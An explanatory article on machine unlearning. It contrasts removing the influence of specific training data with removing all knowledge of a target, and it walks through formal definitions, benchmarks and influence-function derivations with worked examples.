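# Removing the Influence of Training Data versus Removing Knowledge: Two Aims of Machine Unlearning and How Each Is Tested

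## What machine unlearning is for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it loses data, knowledge or behaviour it acquired in training. Researchers took up the problem in the 2010s, largely to help people who wanted their personal data removed from a model. The term now also covers attempts to remove a novel's plot or instructions for making a weapon from a chatbot, so it has come to refer to two different aims. Influence removal means undoing the effect of chosen training examples, so that the model ends up as it would have been without them. Full removal means removing all of the model's knowledge of a target, wherever in the training data that knowledge came from. The same request can require almost no change to the model under influence removal but a drastic change under full removal.

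### Why there is no record to delete

The models at issue are mostly neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. Training sets these numbers, and *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard outline of the process. The algorithm first assigns every parameter a random value. It then draws an example from the training data, compares the model's prediction with the right answer and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the error. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the model predicts the next word. The algorithm works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in those directions.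 It repeats this with other examples, and the predictions improve over a very large number of steps.

A single training example, such as one newspaper article, changes a great many parameters at once, most by a tiny amount, and every other article in the training data changes the same parameters. Each later training step starts from values that the article helped to set, so each later example has a slightly different effect from the one it would have had without the article. Subtracting the article's own step at the end would therefore not produce the model that training without the article would have produced. Training is also partly random, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, because the algorithm takes its examples in small random batches. Two training runs on identical data can end with different parameters, so a difference between two models does not by itself show that their training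 data differed.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, warn against thinking of a model as a database. A photo service can find and erase a picture's file, but nobody can isolate and clear the parameters that hold a given training example, because the same parameters serve everything else the model does. Yet models can reproduce a portion of their training data nearly word for word, and even when a model never repeats an example, an outsider may be able to work out that the developer used it. Tests that judge from a model's outputs whether a particular example was in its training data are called membership inference.

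### Starting again, and what it costs

Developers can search and edit the training data, which suggests a reliable but laborious remedy. The developer divides the data into a forget set, which holds the examples to be removed, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The developer then discards the old model and trains a new one from random parameters on the retain set alone. Nothing in the new model's parameters can come from the forget set, because that set played no part in its training. Researchers call this retraining from scratch, and often describe it as the gold standard. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the original research problem as finding a faster way to imitate the ideal of retraining after every deletion request.

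Routinely retraining a large language model from scratch is impractical. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $490 million. The estimate rests on vague public statements by xAI, and Epoch attaches significant uncertainty to it, but even if the true figure were several times smaller, retraining would not be a sensible response to one person's request. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need more than three months to repeat the run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

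Search engines give a rough idea of how many people might ask for their data to be removed. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could have certain links removed from the results of a search on their names, and by July 2015 Google had received more than a quarter of a million requests, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. Removing links from an index is cheap, but if the developer of a model as expensive as Grok 4 retrained it separately for each of just a thousand requests, the total would be $490 billion at Epoch's estimate.

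*Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) suggests that a company could collect removal requests and leave all the data in question out of its next base model, rather than retrain for each request. Many companies already train a new base model regularly. The drawback is the wait, perhaps as long as a year, during which the old model may stay in use. Bogen and colleagues also mention batching requests, but note that a developer might still have to retrain many times.

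Bourtoule and colleagues tried to reduce the retraining each deletion requires. Their method splits the training data into separate portions, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Each example affects only one model, so to delete it the developer retrains only that model, starting from a copy saved before the example was introduced. This made a handful of deletions 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers, with a loss of less than two percentage points of accuracy in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image-recognition task, the speed-up was only 1.36 times and accuracy fell by about 19 points, though starting from models already trained on other data made the loss much smaller. The developer also has to adopt the scheme before training begins, so it can't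 be used on a model already trained in the ordinary way, as practically every large language model that people want to change has been.

So most unlearning work on language models changes the finished model rather than the training data. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a smaller set of data chosen for some purpose. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model to make the text in the forget set less probable, while also training it on ordinary text to preserve its other abilities. This can take a tiny fraction of the computing that retraining would, but it doesn't guarantee that the result resembles a retrained model. Where nobody can afford to retrain, there is no retrained model to compare it with.

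### How the word came into use

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, published *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Researchers had already studied how to remove training examples from one type of classifier, under the name "decremental learning". Cao and Yang argued for a general ability to forget, partly for privacy. Another reason was security, because an attacker who slips doctored examples into a malware detector's training data can spoil the detector until someone removes them. They also wanted ordinary users to be able to correct mistakes. A member of their laboratory had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Google's recommendation service kept sending the laptop's owner news about the show even after he deleted the search from his history.

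In all of these cases somebody can name the data that should go, and the system should afterwards run as if the data had never existed. Cao and Yang achieved this without retraining by keeping running totals. For example, a spam filter might count how often each word appears in spam and in normal mail. Forgetting a message then means subtracting its words from the counts and recomputing the filter. They showed that many of the learning algorithms then in use can take a similar form. One detector of malicious JavaScript could forget an example in less than a second, while retraining took more than a day. But the method only works if the model can be computed from a few sums. Bourtoule and colleagues noted in 2019 that no efficient way of training deep neural networks has that form, which is much of the reason unlearning became a hard problem again as neural networks became widespread.

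The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, meanwhile gave machine unlearning a practical purpose. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure, better known as the right to be forgotten. They can ask for their personal data to be deleted when, for instance, they withdraw their consent or the data are no longer needed (Ren, Xing and colleagues, *SoK*, 2025). How far this right applies to trained models is still disputed, but researchers mostly assumed that it did apply, and for years a deletion request under Article 17 was the standard example in papers on unlearning.

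Language models widened the range of things people wanted removed. Developers train them on text from across the web, which includes private details, pirated novels and some dangerous science. Liu sorts the resulting demands into two groups. In access revocation, the owner of some data wants it withdrawn from the model. In model correction, the developer wants to remove something undesirable, such as an outdated fact or a dangerous skill, and whose text it came from matters little. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) lists work described as unlearning that targets the Harry Potter books, artistic styles, and knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons. According to Liu, the Harry Potter work used the language model GPT-4 to produce fine-tuning material, in the form of plausible alternatives to the original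 text in which Harry might study baking instead of magic.

With targets like these, nobody can supply a complete forget set. Liu's example is the statement that Joe Biden is the US president, which appears in language models' training data in countless wordings, across news articles, books and casual messages. Finding every trace of such a fact in trillions of words would be a large project in itself. The examples a developer gives an unlearning method are therefore a sample of the text on the subject, and the developer hopes the method will also remove what the model learned from the rest.

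Two groups of critics object to this broader use of the term and have proposed opposite solutions. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of a precisely specified set of training data and find other names for everything else. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behaviour. For now, readers who see the word in a title cannot tell which aim the work has.

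### One web page

Suppose a woman asks a developer to remove from its language model an old blog post she wrote about winning a regional chess championship. The local newspaper also reported her win, the chess club lists her among its past winners, and several forum discussions mention it. The developer retrains the entire model from scratch without her post. When someone asks the new model who won the championship that year, it still gives her name, because the other pages were in its training data.

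This fully succeeds as influence removal, because the model is exactly what training without the post produces. Her phrasing and any details found only in the post can no longer affect it. But it fails as full removal, because removing the fact itself would require the developer to deal with the newspaper report, the club's list and the forum threads too. She mentioned none of these, and other people may want to keep some of them. Fine-tuning the original model until it stopped giving her name would not settle her request either, because the model could still retain other things it learned from the post.

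Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, produced a version of this situation with images. They built datasets in which target pictures had near-copies, removed a target, retrained from scratch, and used a technique that reconstructs training images from a finished model. The reconstruction still looked like the target when near-copies remained in the training data, but not when there had been none. Xu and colleagues count this as a shortcoming of retraining itself, because they take a picture's influence to include whatever similar pictures share with it. Most of the field uses the word differently and treats the retrained model as the standard for influence removal, so in the usual sense retraining cannot fall short. Their experiments with language models, which used 50 paraphrases of each target, are harder to interpret because retraining was too expensive and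 they tested only approximate methods. After most of these methods were applied, the model still answered the paraphrased questions better than it had before seeing the material. Without a retrained model for comparison, one cannot tell how much of that ability even perfect influence removal would have left.

How much the two aims differ in a given case depends on what else is in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a forget set of two circles and a star, taken from a dataset with plenty of other circles but few other stars. A model retrained without the three shapes still gets the circles right but now gets the star wrong. Similarly, if the chess result had appeared only on the woman's blog, retraining without her post would probably have removed the fact as well as the post's influence.

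## The two targets defined

Whether a retrained model can still give the chess result depends on the other pages in its training data, so a precise definition of either aim has to specify a comparison model and its training data. For influence removal, the comparison model is trained on everything except the forget set. Researchers have used variants of this standard since 2019, but they have no agreed standard for removing knowledge completely. One proposed test also compares the model with a retrained one, while another checks the model's weights for any trace of the answer. A model can pass the first test and fail the second.

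### Influence removal

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and researchers had to stop using their data. Suppose a team has trained a model to diagnose a disease from the records of *n* patients, and one patient withdraws. Ginart and colleagues want the updated model to look as if the team had trained it on the other *n* − 1 patients' records.

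Stating this exactly takes some notation. Let *D* be the training data and *S* the forget set, so that *D* \ *S* is the retain set. Let *A* be the training procedure and *A*(*D*) the model it produces from *D*. The unlearning procedure *U* receives the finished model, the forget set and the training data, and produces a changed model. It achieves exact unlearning if, for every dataset and every forget set,

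$$U(A(D), S, D) \overset{d}{=} A(D \setminus S)$$

The *d* above the equals sign means "equal in distribution". Training is partly random, so the retrained reference on the right-hand side is a range of possible models, some more likely than others. The condition holds when the procedures on both sides are equally likely to produce any given kind of model. According to *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020), Ginart and colleagues gave the first definition that allows for randomness. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still uses the same condition.

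Retraining from scratch automatically meets the condition, so the challenge is to meet it with less computation. Ginart and colleagues did this for k-means clustering, which sorts data points into *k* groups and represents each group by the average of its members. One of their two methods rounds those averages to the points of a coarse grid. Removing one patient from a group of thousands barely moves the average, so the rounded value usually stays the same. The method checks whether the rounded values would have been the same without that patient. If so, the old model is already the one that retraining would have produced. Across six datasets, the two methods made deletion more than 100 times faster on average than retraining with a standard algorithm.

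Exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, as Yoon and colleagues note, so most work accepts an approximation. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, and Neel and colleagues took their measure of closeness from differential privacy, a theory of how to release statistics without exposing individuals. A procedure achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set *T* of possible models, both of these hold:

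$$\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in T] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in T] + \delta$$

The set *T* can be treated as a yes-or-no test, which a model passes if it is in the set. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the pass rates of retrained and unlearned models, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance for cases where the ratio limit fails. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.00001, if 20% of retrained models pass a test, then between about 18.1% and 22.1% of unlearned models must pass it. The δ matters most for rare events. If no retrained model ever outputs a certain patient's record, an unlearned model may do so in at most one run in 100,000. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning again.

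Requiring an unlearned model's weights to be close to those of a retrained model is not enough, because even a small difference can reveal that a deleted example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this using a small model in which each training example controls one weight, which stays at zero unless that example is in the training data. If a removal method shrinks the weight from 3 to 0.001, the nonzero value still reveals that the example was there. Guo and colleagues therefore add random noise during training to hide such remnants. Neel and colleagues instead take a few more training steps on the retained data and then add noise to the parameters. The main guarantees in both papers are for mathematically simple models, such as linear classifiers, and do not cover ordinary neural networks.

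A developer also has to decide what to compare with the retrained model. Neel and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which everything the developer stores must be indistinguishable from what retraining would produce, and a looser one, in which only what the developer publishes must meet that standard and a private working copy may still depend on the deleted data. Yoon and colleagues would accept comparing the models' outputs instead of their parameters, as long as the reference model is still retrained without the forget set.

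None of these versions guarantees privacy. Ginart and colleagues point out that an algorithm that published its entire dataset would allow perfect deletion, because it could publish the dataset again with one row missing. Anyone who had kept the first copy could then see whose row was gone. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* shows that people who never asked for deletion can be exposed too. For some tasks, under any definition that perfect retraining satisfies, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct essentially all the training data.

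### Full removal

Triantafillou and colleagues keep the comparison with a retrained model but leave out more data. Let *S*<sup>full</sup> be the complete set of training examples that capture some concept or behaviour, and let the forget set *S* contain representative examples from it. Full removal in this counterfactual version requires that

$$U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$$

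where the wavy sign means that the two sides are indistinguishable in distribution, by whatever measure of closeness one adopts. The developer may supply fifty pages about a subject, but the result has to match a model that never saw any page about it.

Triantafillou and colleagues call this definition a sketch, and it does not settle what the target is when *S* is smaller than *S*<sup>full</sup>. Three web pages about the chess championship are equally good samples of pages about that championship, about the winner, and about chess in the region, and each reading gives a different retrained reference. With large language models, researchers often don't know which training examples taught the model something, and the pages they use as a forget set may never have been in the training data. The definition also assumes that the relevant examples could, in principle, be identified. An image model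 can learn to detect edges from almost any photograph, so there is no natural set to leave out, and Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such general capabilities.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose an absolute version that involves no retraining. Their example is whether the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) was 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a parallel world in which it is 1949 and every text reflects that. A developer in each world trains a model and then removes the fact. If the removal is complete, the two models should differ only through the chance variation between training runs, and nobody who inspects the weights should be able to tell which world a model came from. In symbols,

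$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

Here θ is the weights after training, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *Y* is the correct answer, treated as random. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely, the initial uncertainty about the answer is one bit. With zero mutual information, even someone who could interpret every weight would name the right year only half the time. If they could name it nine times out of ten, the weights would have to contain at least 0.53 bits of information about it.

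This rules out some results that could pass for success. Suppose a developer trains the model so hard against "1948" that it always answers 1949. Someone with access to the weights could still work out the correct answer, because it is the one year the model now avoids.

Deeb and Roger apply the condition only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A model that knows what the WHO is can rule out most dates in history as its founding date without having seen the correct one, and they do not want to remove that general knowledge. They also concede that the condition may be stronger than safety requires, since information that is hard enough to extract might do no harm in practice. Nobody can compute the mutual information directly for a large model, so they estimate it by retraining the model on some of the removed facts and checking whether it recovers others.

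A developer could also satisfy the condition by replacing all the weights with random numbers, which would make the model useless. The condition therefore needs a separate requirement that the model keep its other abilities. The counterfactual version already includes that requirement, because the retrained reference has learned from all the remaining data.

### Facts that follow from other facts

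The two versions of full removal give different results when the answer can be inferred from the retained data. Suppose a developer leaves out every page that gives the WHO's founding year but keeps a page about its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A retrained model may well infer 1948 from that page. If the anniversary page lies outside *S*<sup>full</sup>, this retrained model is the reference, and any model that matches it passes the counterfactual test. Such a model fails the absolute test, because in the parallel world the anniversary would have been in 1999 and the weights would differ accordingly. The developer could make the two versions agree by including the anniversary page in *S*<sup>full</sup>. But then any page that gives a clue to the year might also belong there, and the definition does not determine which of them to include.

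*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found such clues in actual models after unlearning. In one case, the target was the fact that Bridgewater Township is in Somerset County, New Jersey. The study's uncertainty score for this fact rose from 0.59 to 1.48, which looks like successful removal. But the score remained much lower for two related facts, at 0.39 for Bridgewater bordering Bernardsville and 0.76 for Bernardsville being in Somerset County. Together these facts strongly hint at the target but don't prove it, because neighbouring towns can be in different counties. In another case, the model had apparently lost the fact that Oxford Properties owns Brookfield Place in Toronto but kept both links in a chain of ownership that leads there.

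*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) defines deep unlearning using the deductive closure of the facts a model still holds, meaning everything one can derive from them by repeatedly applying a fixed set of logical rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact only if the fact is not in that closure. To remove the fact that Ann is Ben's grandmother, for example, a developer would also have to remove either the fact that Ann is Carl's mother or the fact that Carl is Ben's father. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as reasoning backwards from a fact to the premises that would allow someone to rebuild it. Deep unlearning is still a weaker requirement than zero mutual information, because it covers only what follows by the listed rules and ignores clues that merely make an answer more likely, such as the Bridgewater one.

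Removing the premises can damage knowledge that people want to keep. *UnUnlearning* (2024) illustrates this with a toy model in which a tiger is a big, striped cat. Even if a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, the concepts of cats, size and stripes remain, and a user can combine them to reconstruct it. The developer could remove stripes as well, but that would damage the model's concept of a zebra. The same problem arises in a more serious case, a model that should help with school chemistry but not with bombs.

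### Self-influence and cross-influence

How far influence removal should change a model depends on how much the forget set affected it. For a single example, researchers define this by comparing models trained with the example and models trained without it. Triantafillou and colleagues use a memorization score that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced in 2020. For example *i*, with input *x<sub>i</sub>* and correct answer *y<sub>i</sub>*,

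$$\text{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the probability that a model *f*, trained on all the data, predicts the example's label. The second is the same probability for a model trained on everything except that example. The difference is the example's self-influence, or how much training on the example changes the model's prediction for it. Suppose somebody has labelled a photograph of a cat "chair". If 95% of models trained on the photograph call it a chair, and 1% of models trained without it do, its self-influence is 0.94. An ordinary cat photograph labelled "cat" might score close to zero, because the model can learn to recognise it from the other cat pictures.

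Cross-influence is the effect of example *i* on the prediction for a different example *j*:

$$\text{xinf}(A, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

Triantafillou and colleagues use the two quantities to predict what influence removal should do. If the forget set has low self-influence and low cross-influence, the right action is to leave the model alone, because retraining would produce much the same thing. If it has high self-influence and low cross-influence, as the mislabelled cat probably does, the model should lose those examples and nothing else. If both are high, the model should lose the examples and also get worse at others. (The formulas also allow low self-influence with high cross-influence, a combination they don't list. The model would then keep the removed example and get worse at others.)

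Yoon and colleagues give an example of high cross-influence in which a developer trains its model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another company's model, and the developer's model becomes better at mathematics in general. Later the developer has to remove the solutions. If a model retrained without them would lack the extra skill, influence removal requires removing that skill too, even on problems that look nothing like the originals. Influence removal can therefore remove much more than what the forget set contains.

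### One page or a thousand

An invented example can quantify the difference between the two aims. Suppose that 1,000 pages in a language model's training data state that a certain bridge opened in 1931. One of them, page 417, is also the only page anywhere that names the bridge's first night watchman. The developer can retrain as often as it likes, and records how often the resulting models correctly answer questions about the two facts.

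| Pages left out of training | Pages still stating the year | Models giving the right year | Models naming the watchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 98% | 40% |
| Page 417 | 999 | 98% | 0% |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 2% | 0% |

If the request is to remove the influence of page 417, the target is the second row. The model should forget the watchman but still give the opening year as reliably as before, 98% of the time. If page 417 had contained nothing distinctive, the developer should have done nothing, and any method that lowered that figure would have moved the model away from its target. If the developer instead uses the same forget set as a sample in order to remove all knowledge of the opening year, the counterfactual target is the last row, where models give the year 2% of the time, no better than a reasonable guess.

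The last row also loses the information about the watchman, which nobody asked to remove, because each example in the table is a whole page. If each example were a sentence, leaving out *S*<sup>full</sup> would remove the sentences about the year and could keep the one about the watchman.

Each page has an influence of about zero on the year when the other 999 stay in place, yet the 1,000 pages together account for 96 percentage points. Scores for single examples can therefore mislead when the forget set is large. Triantafillou and colleagues write that if a forget set contains only examples with very low memorization scores, influence removal should leave the model as it is. That is right as long as enough similar examples remain outside the forget set. If the forget set is all 1,000 pages, every page still has a low score, but leaving the model alone would be a serious error because the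 pages have a large influence as a group.

Models trained with differential privacy show the same divergence by design. Such training limits how much any one example can change the result, using the same pair of inequalities as (ε, δ)-unlearning, with the original model in place of the unlearned one. Guo and colleagues observe that removing a single example can therefore require no action at all. But a differentially private model can still learn the bridge's opening year from 1,000 pages, provided it depends very little on any one of them, and removing the year fully would then require changing the model substantially. The guarantee also weakens quickly for groups. In the simplest case, removing *k* examples multiplies ε by *k*. With ε at 0.1, the permitted ratio between probabilities is about 1.1 for one example but 148 for fifty, which is almost no guarantee. Guo and colleagues add that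 most differentially private models are significantly less accurate than models trained without it.

In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a real test that follows the same pattern as the bridge example. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has twelve professors of its own. When a developer removes one document, the model should lose that document's exact wording and the facts about its twelve unique professors, but keep the facts about the sixty that the other documents still describe. Most of the nine unlearning methods they tried could remove the wording, but they often failed to remove the deeper knowledge specific to the document without also damaging the shared facts.

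The aims coincide when the forget set contains every example of the target, so that *S* and *S*<sup>full</sup> are the same set. In the table, a request to remove the influence of all 1,000 pages and a request to remove the opening year both lead to the last row. The absolute version of full removal also gives the same result if nothing in the retained data hints at the year. Benchmarks about invented people can be built to meet these conditions. Jeung and colleagues describe one called TOFU, in which everything the model knows about a set of fictitious authors comes from fine-tuning. When the forget set holds all the text about an author, a good score on TOFU doesn't show which aim a method would achieve in a case where the two differ.

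### The dispute over the word

Two papers show how easily the two definitions are conflated. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) starts with influence removal, defining the forget set as part of the training data and the ideal result as a model retrained without it. For requests about particular entities, however, it takes the forget set to be the model's knowledge about them. That knowledge is not a subset of the training data, so the original definition no longer determines what the retrained model would be. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) defines unlearning as the removal of specified knowledge or data influence, which covers both aims.

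Triantafillou and colleagues call influence removal "untraining" because it reverses training, which in machine learning ordinarily means reducing a model's errors on a finite set of examples. Learning means doing well on the wider range of cases those examples came from, so they reserve "unlearning" for removal that reaches beyond the given examples.

Yoon and colleagues would keep the term "machine unlearning" for influence removal, because the forget set and the retrained reference fix its goal regardless of what anyone wants the model to know. When the aim is to remove knowledge, somebody has to choose the target. A request to forget the novelist Stephen King could cover his life, his books, quotations from them or discussions of the film adaptations. Forgetting how to make bombs might mean refusing step-by-step instructions or losing a good deal of chemistry. They consider these policy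 choices, and would describe methods for removing knowledge by what they do, such as suppressing certain outputs, editing facts or training the model to refuse.

The two proposals are more alike than their terms suggest. If somebody could list every example in *S*<sup>full</sup>, removing a concept in the counterfactual sense would be influence removal with a larger forget set, and Yoon and colleagues would have to call it machine unlearning too. The proposals disagree about targets that nobody can list. Triantafillou and colleagues think a retrained reference still gives such a target a meaning, even if nobody can build the reference. For Yoon and colleagues, a policy defines the target. The Stephen King example seems to support them, because one must decide what counts as knowledge of King before "every example" has a meaning. Once someone has decided, though, the counterfactual definition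 provides a standard that a list of forbidden answers does not.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Erasure Illusion*, make much the same distinction under different names. Their "data-level" unlearning corresponds to influence removal and suits privacy, while their "knowledge-level" unlearning corresponds to full removal and suits copyright and safety. They focus on the knowledge level but say they are not proposing a new definition, and their formal conditions still use the data-level standard, which compares the model with one that has not trained on the forget set. In the bridge example, a model that still gives the year 98% of the time would pass that comparison.

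One objection is that users care about a model's answers, so a model that reliably withholds something has forgotten it in every sense that matters. Yoon and colleagues agree that withholding is often enough, but think that calling it "unlearning" overstates the result, because the effect of the data may remain and reappear under different questions. Another objection is that a retrained model may be the wrong standard, since it might make up an answer where it lacks evidence, or give the answer that was meant to be removed because other sources contain it. Yoon and colleagues reply that influence removal was never meant to guarantee accuracy or silence. If a client wants the model to stay silent about something that authorised data still contain, that is a separate requirement with its own test.

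Others would keep "unlearning" as an umbrella term and add a qualifier, as in "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and a reference model. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with those labels. They find it unclear whether "data unlearning" refers to the method or to its result, since removing specific data may change nothing or erase a whole concept.

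Triantafillou and colleagues argue that shared terms would help researchers choose suitable methods and compare findings, against the view that terms don't matter so long as each paper states its problem clearly. They cite work on corrupted training data in which methods designed for influence removal failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. Someone who knew that the methods aimed only to remove the forget set's influence would have expected this, because the other corrupted examples still influenced the model. Even so, a sentence naming the retrained reference would probably prevent most such misunderstandings, and researchers can write one before the field agrees on terms. The experiments then have to follow the stated definition. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* gives its definition as an equation, but its experiments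 don't follow it.

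## Estimating the influence of training examples

The developer in the bridge example could retrain as often as it liked, but real developers of language models rarely can. Researchers therefore try to predict the result of retraining without doing it. Methods that predict how a model's outputs depend on its training examples are called data attribution. The best known is the influence function, a formula that estimates how a trained model would change if one of its examples were given slightly less weight. It works well for simple models but often poorly for neural networks. A method from 2025 does far better, but analysing a single prediction with it takes several times as much computation as training the model.

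### Deriving the influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The effect of deleting a training example is hard to calculate directly because deletion changes the training data abruptly. Koh and Liang therefore estimate it by calculating how the model responds to a tiny change in the example's weight, then extrapolating from that rate of change to a full deletion.

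Suppose there are *n* training examples, and let *L*(*z*, θ) be the loss on example *z* of a model with parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Call these parameters θ̂. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\big[R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

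When ε is zero, the training objective is unchanged. When ε is −1/*n*, the extra term cancels *z*'s share of the average loss, so the best parameters are those that training without *z* would produce.

At the lowest point of any smooth curve the slope is zero. A model has one slope for each parameter, and the list of all of them is the gradient, written ∇. At the new minimum, therefore,

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_{\varepsilon}) = 0$$

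Let Δ be the distance the parameters have moved, θ̂<sub>ε</sub> − θ̂. If it is small, the gradient of *R* at the new parameters is roughly its gradient at the old ones plus *H*Δ. Here *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how much each slope changes when each parameter moves. The gradient of *R* at the old parameters was zero, because they minimised *R*. Ignoring the tiny terms that multiply ε by Δ leaves

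$$H\Delta + \varepsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The influence function is the rate at which the parameters move as ε grows from zero, which is −*H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*L*(*z*, θ̂). Setting ε to −1/*n* gives the estimate for deleting the example:

$$\hat\theta_{-z} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

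The gradient in this formula measures how strongly the example pulled on the parameters. An example that the model fits perfectly has zero gradient, so its estimated influence is also zero. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other examples. If moving the parameters in some direction would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data, deleting *z* moves them only slightly in that direction.

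Users mostly care about a model's predictions rather than its parameters. To estimate the change in the loss on some test example, one multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of that loss:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If the test example is *z* itself, the result estimates the self-influence of *z*; otherwise, it estimates its cross-influence. Both are measured in loss rather than in the probability of a correct answer.

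Koh and Liang show why the Hessian matters with a simple classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the formula, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7, and every training image of a 1 appeared to hurt. When they included it, many of the harmful images were 7s. To the model, these 7s were so different from the test image that training on them lowered its confidence that the test image was a 7.

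### The mean of four numbers

Suppose a developer trains a model that has one parameter, θ, and always predicts θ. The training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. If the developer deletes the 10 and retrains, θ becomes 2.

To apply the influence function, start with the gradient for the 10, which is 4 − 10 = −6. The second derivative of the loss is 1 for every example, so the Hessian is just the number 1. The estimate is therefore

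$$4 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 \times (-6) = 2.5$$

The estimate has the right direction but captures only three quarters of the change. In this case, the best parameter at any extra weight ε is exactly (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and this formula shows where the estimate goes wrong.

| Share of the 10's weight removed | Exact parameter | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 20% | 3.68 | 3.70 |
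| 60% | 2.94 | 3.10 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The influence function approximates the curve of exact values with a straight line that touches the curve at its starting point. The approximation is close for small changes and becomes less accurate as the change grows.

A Newton step usually does better. It uses the gradient and the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data, still measured at the old parameters, and moves to the lowest point of the parabola that matches them:

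$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - H_{-z}^{-1}\,\nabla R_{-z}(\hat\theta)$$

Here *R*<sub>−*z*</sub> is the average loss on everything except *z*, and *H*<sub>−*z*</sub> is its Hessian. At θ = 4, the gradients for 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 1, which average 2. The Hessian is still 1, so the step gives 4 − 2 = 2, exactly the right answer. The step is exact because squared loss is a parabola, unlike the loss of a neural network.

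Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, give the equivalent formula for a whole forget set. If the forget set makes up a fraction ρ of the training data, retraining moves the parameters by about

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,H_{R}^{-1}\,\nabla L_{F}(\hat\theta)$$

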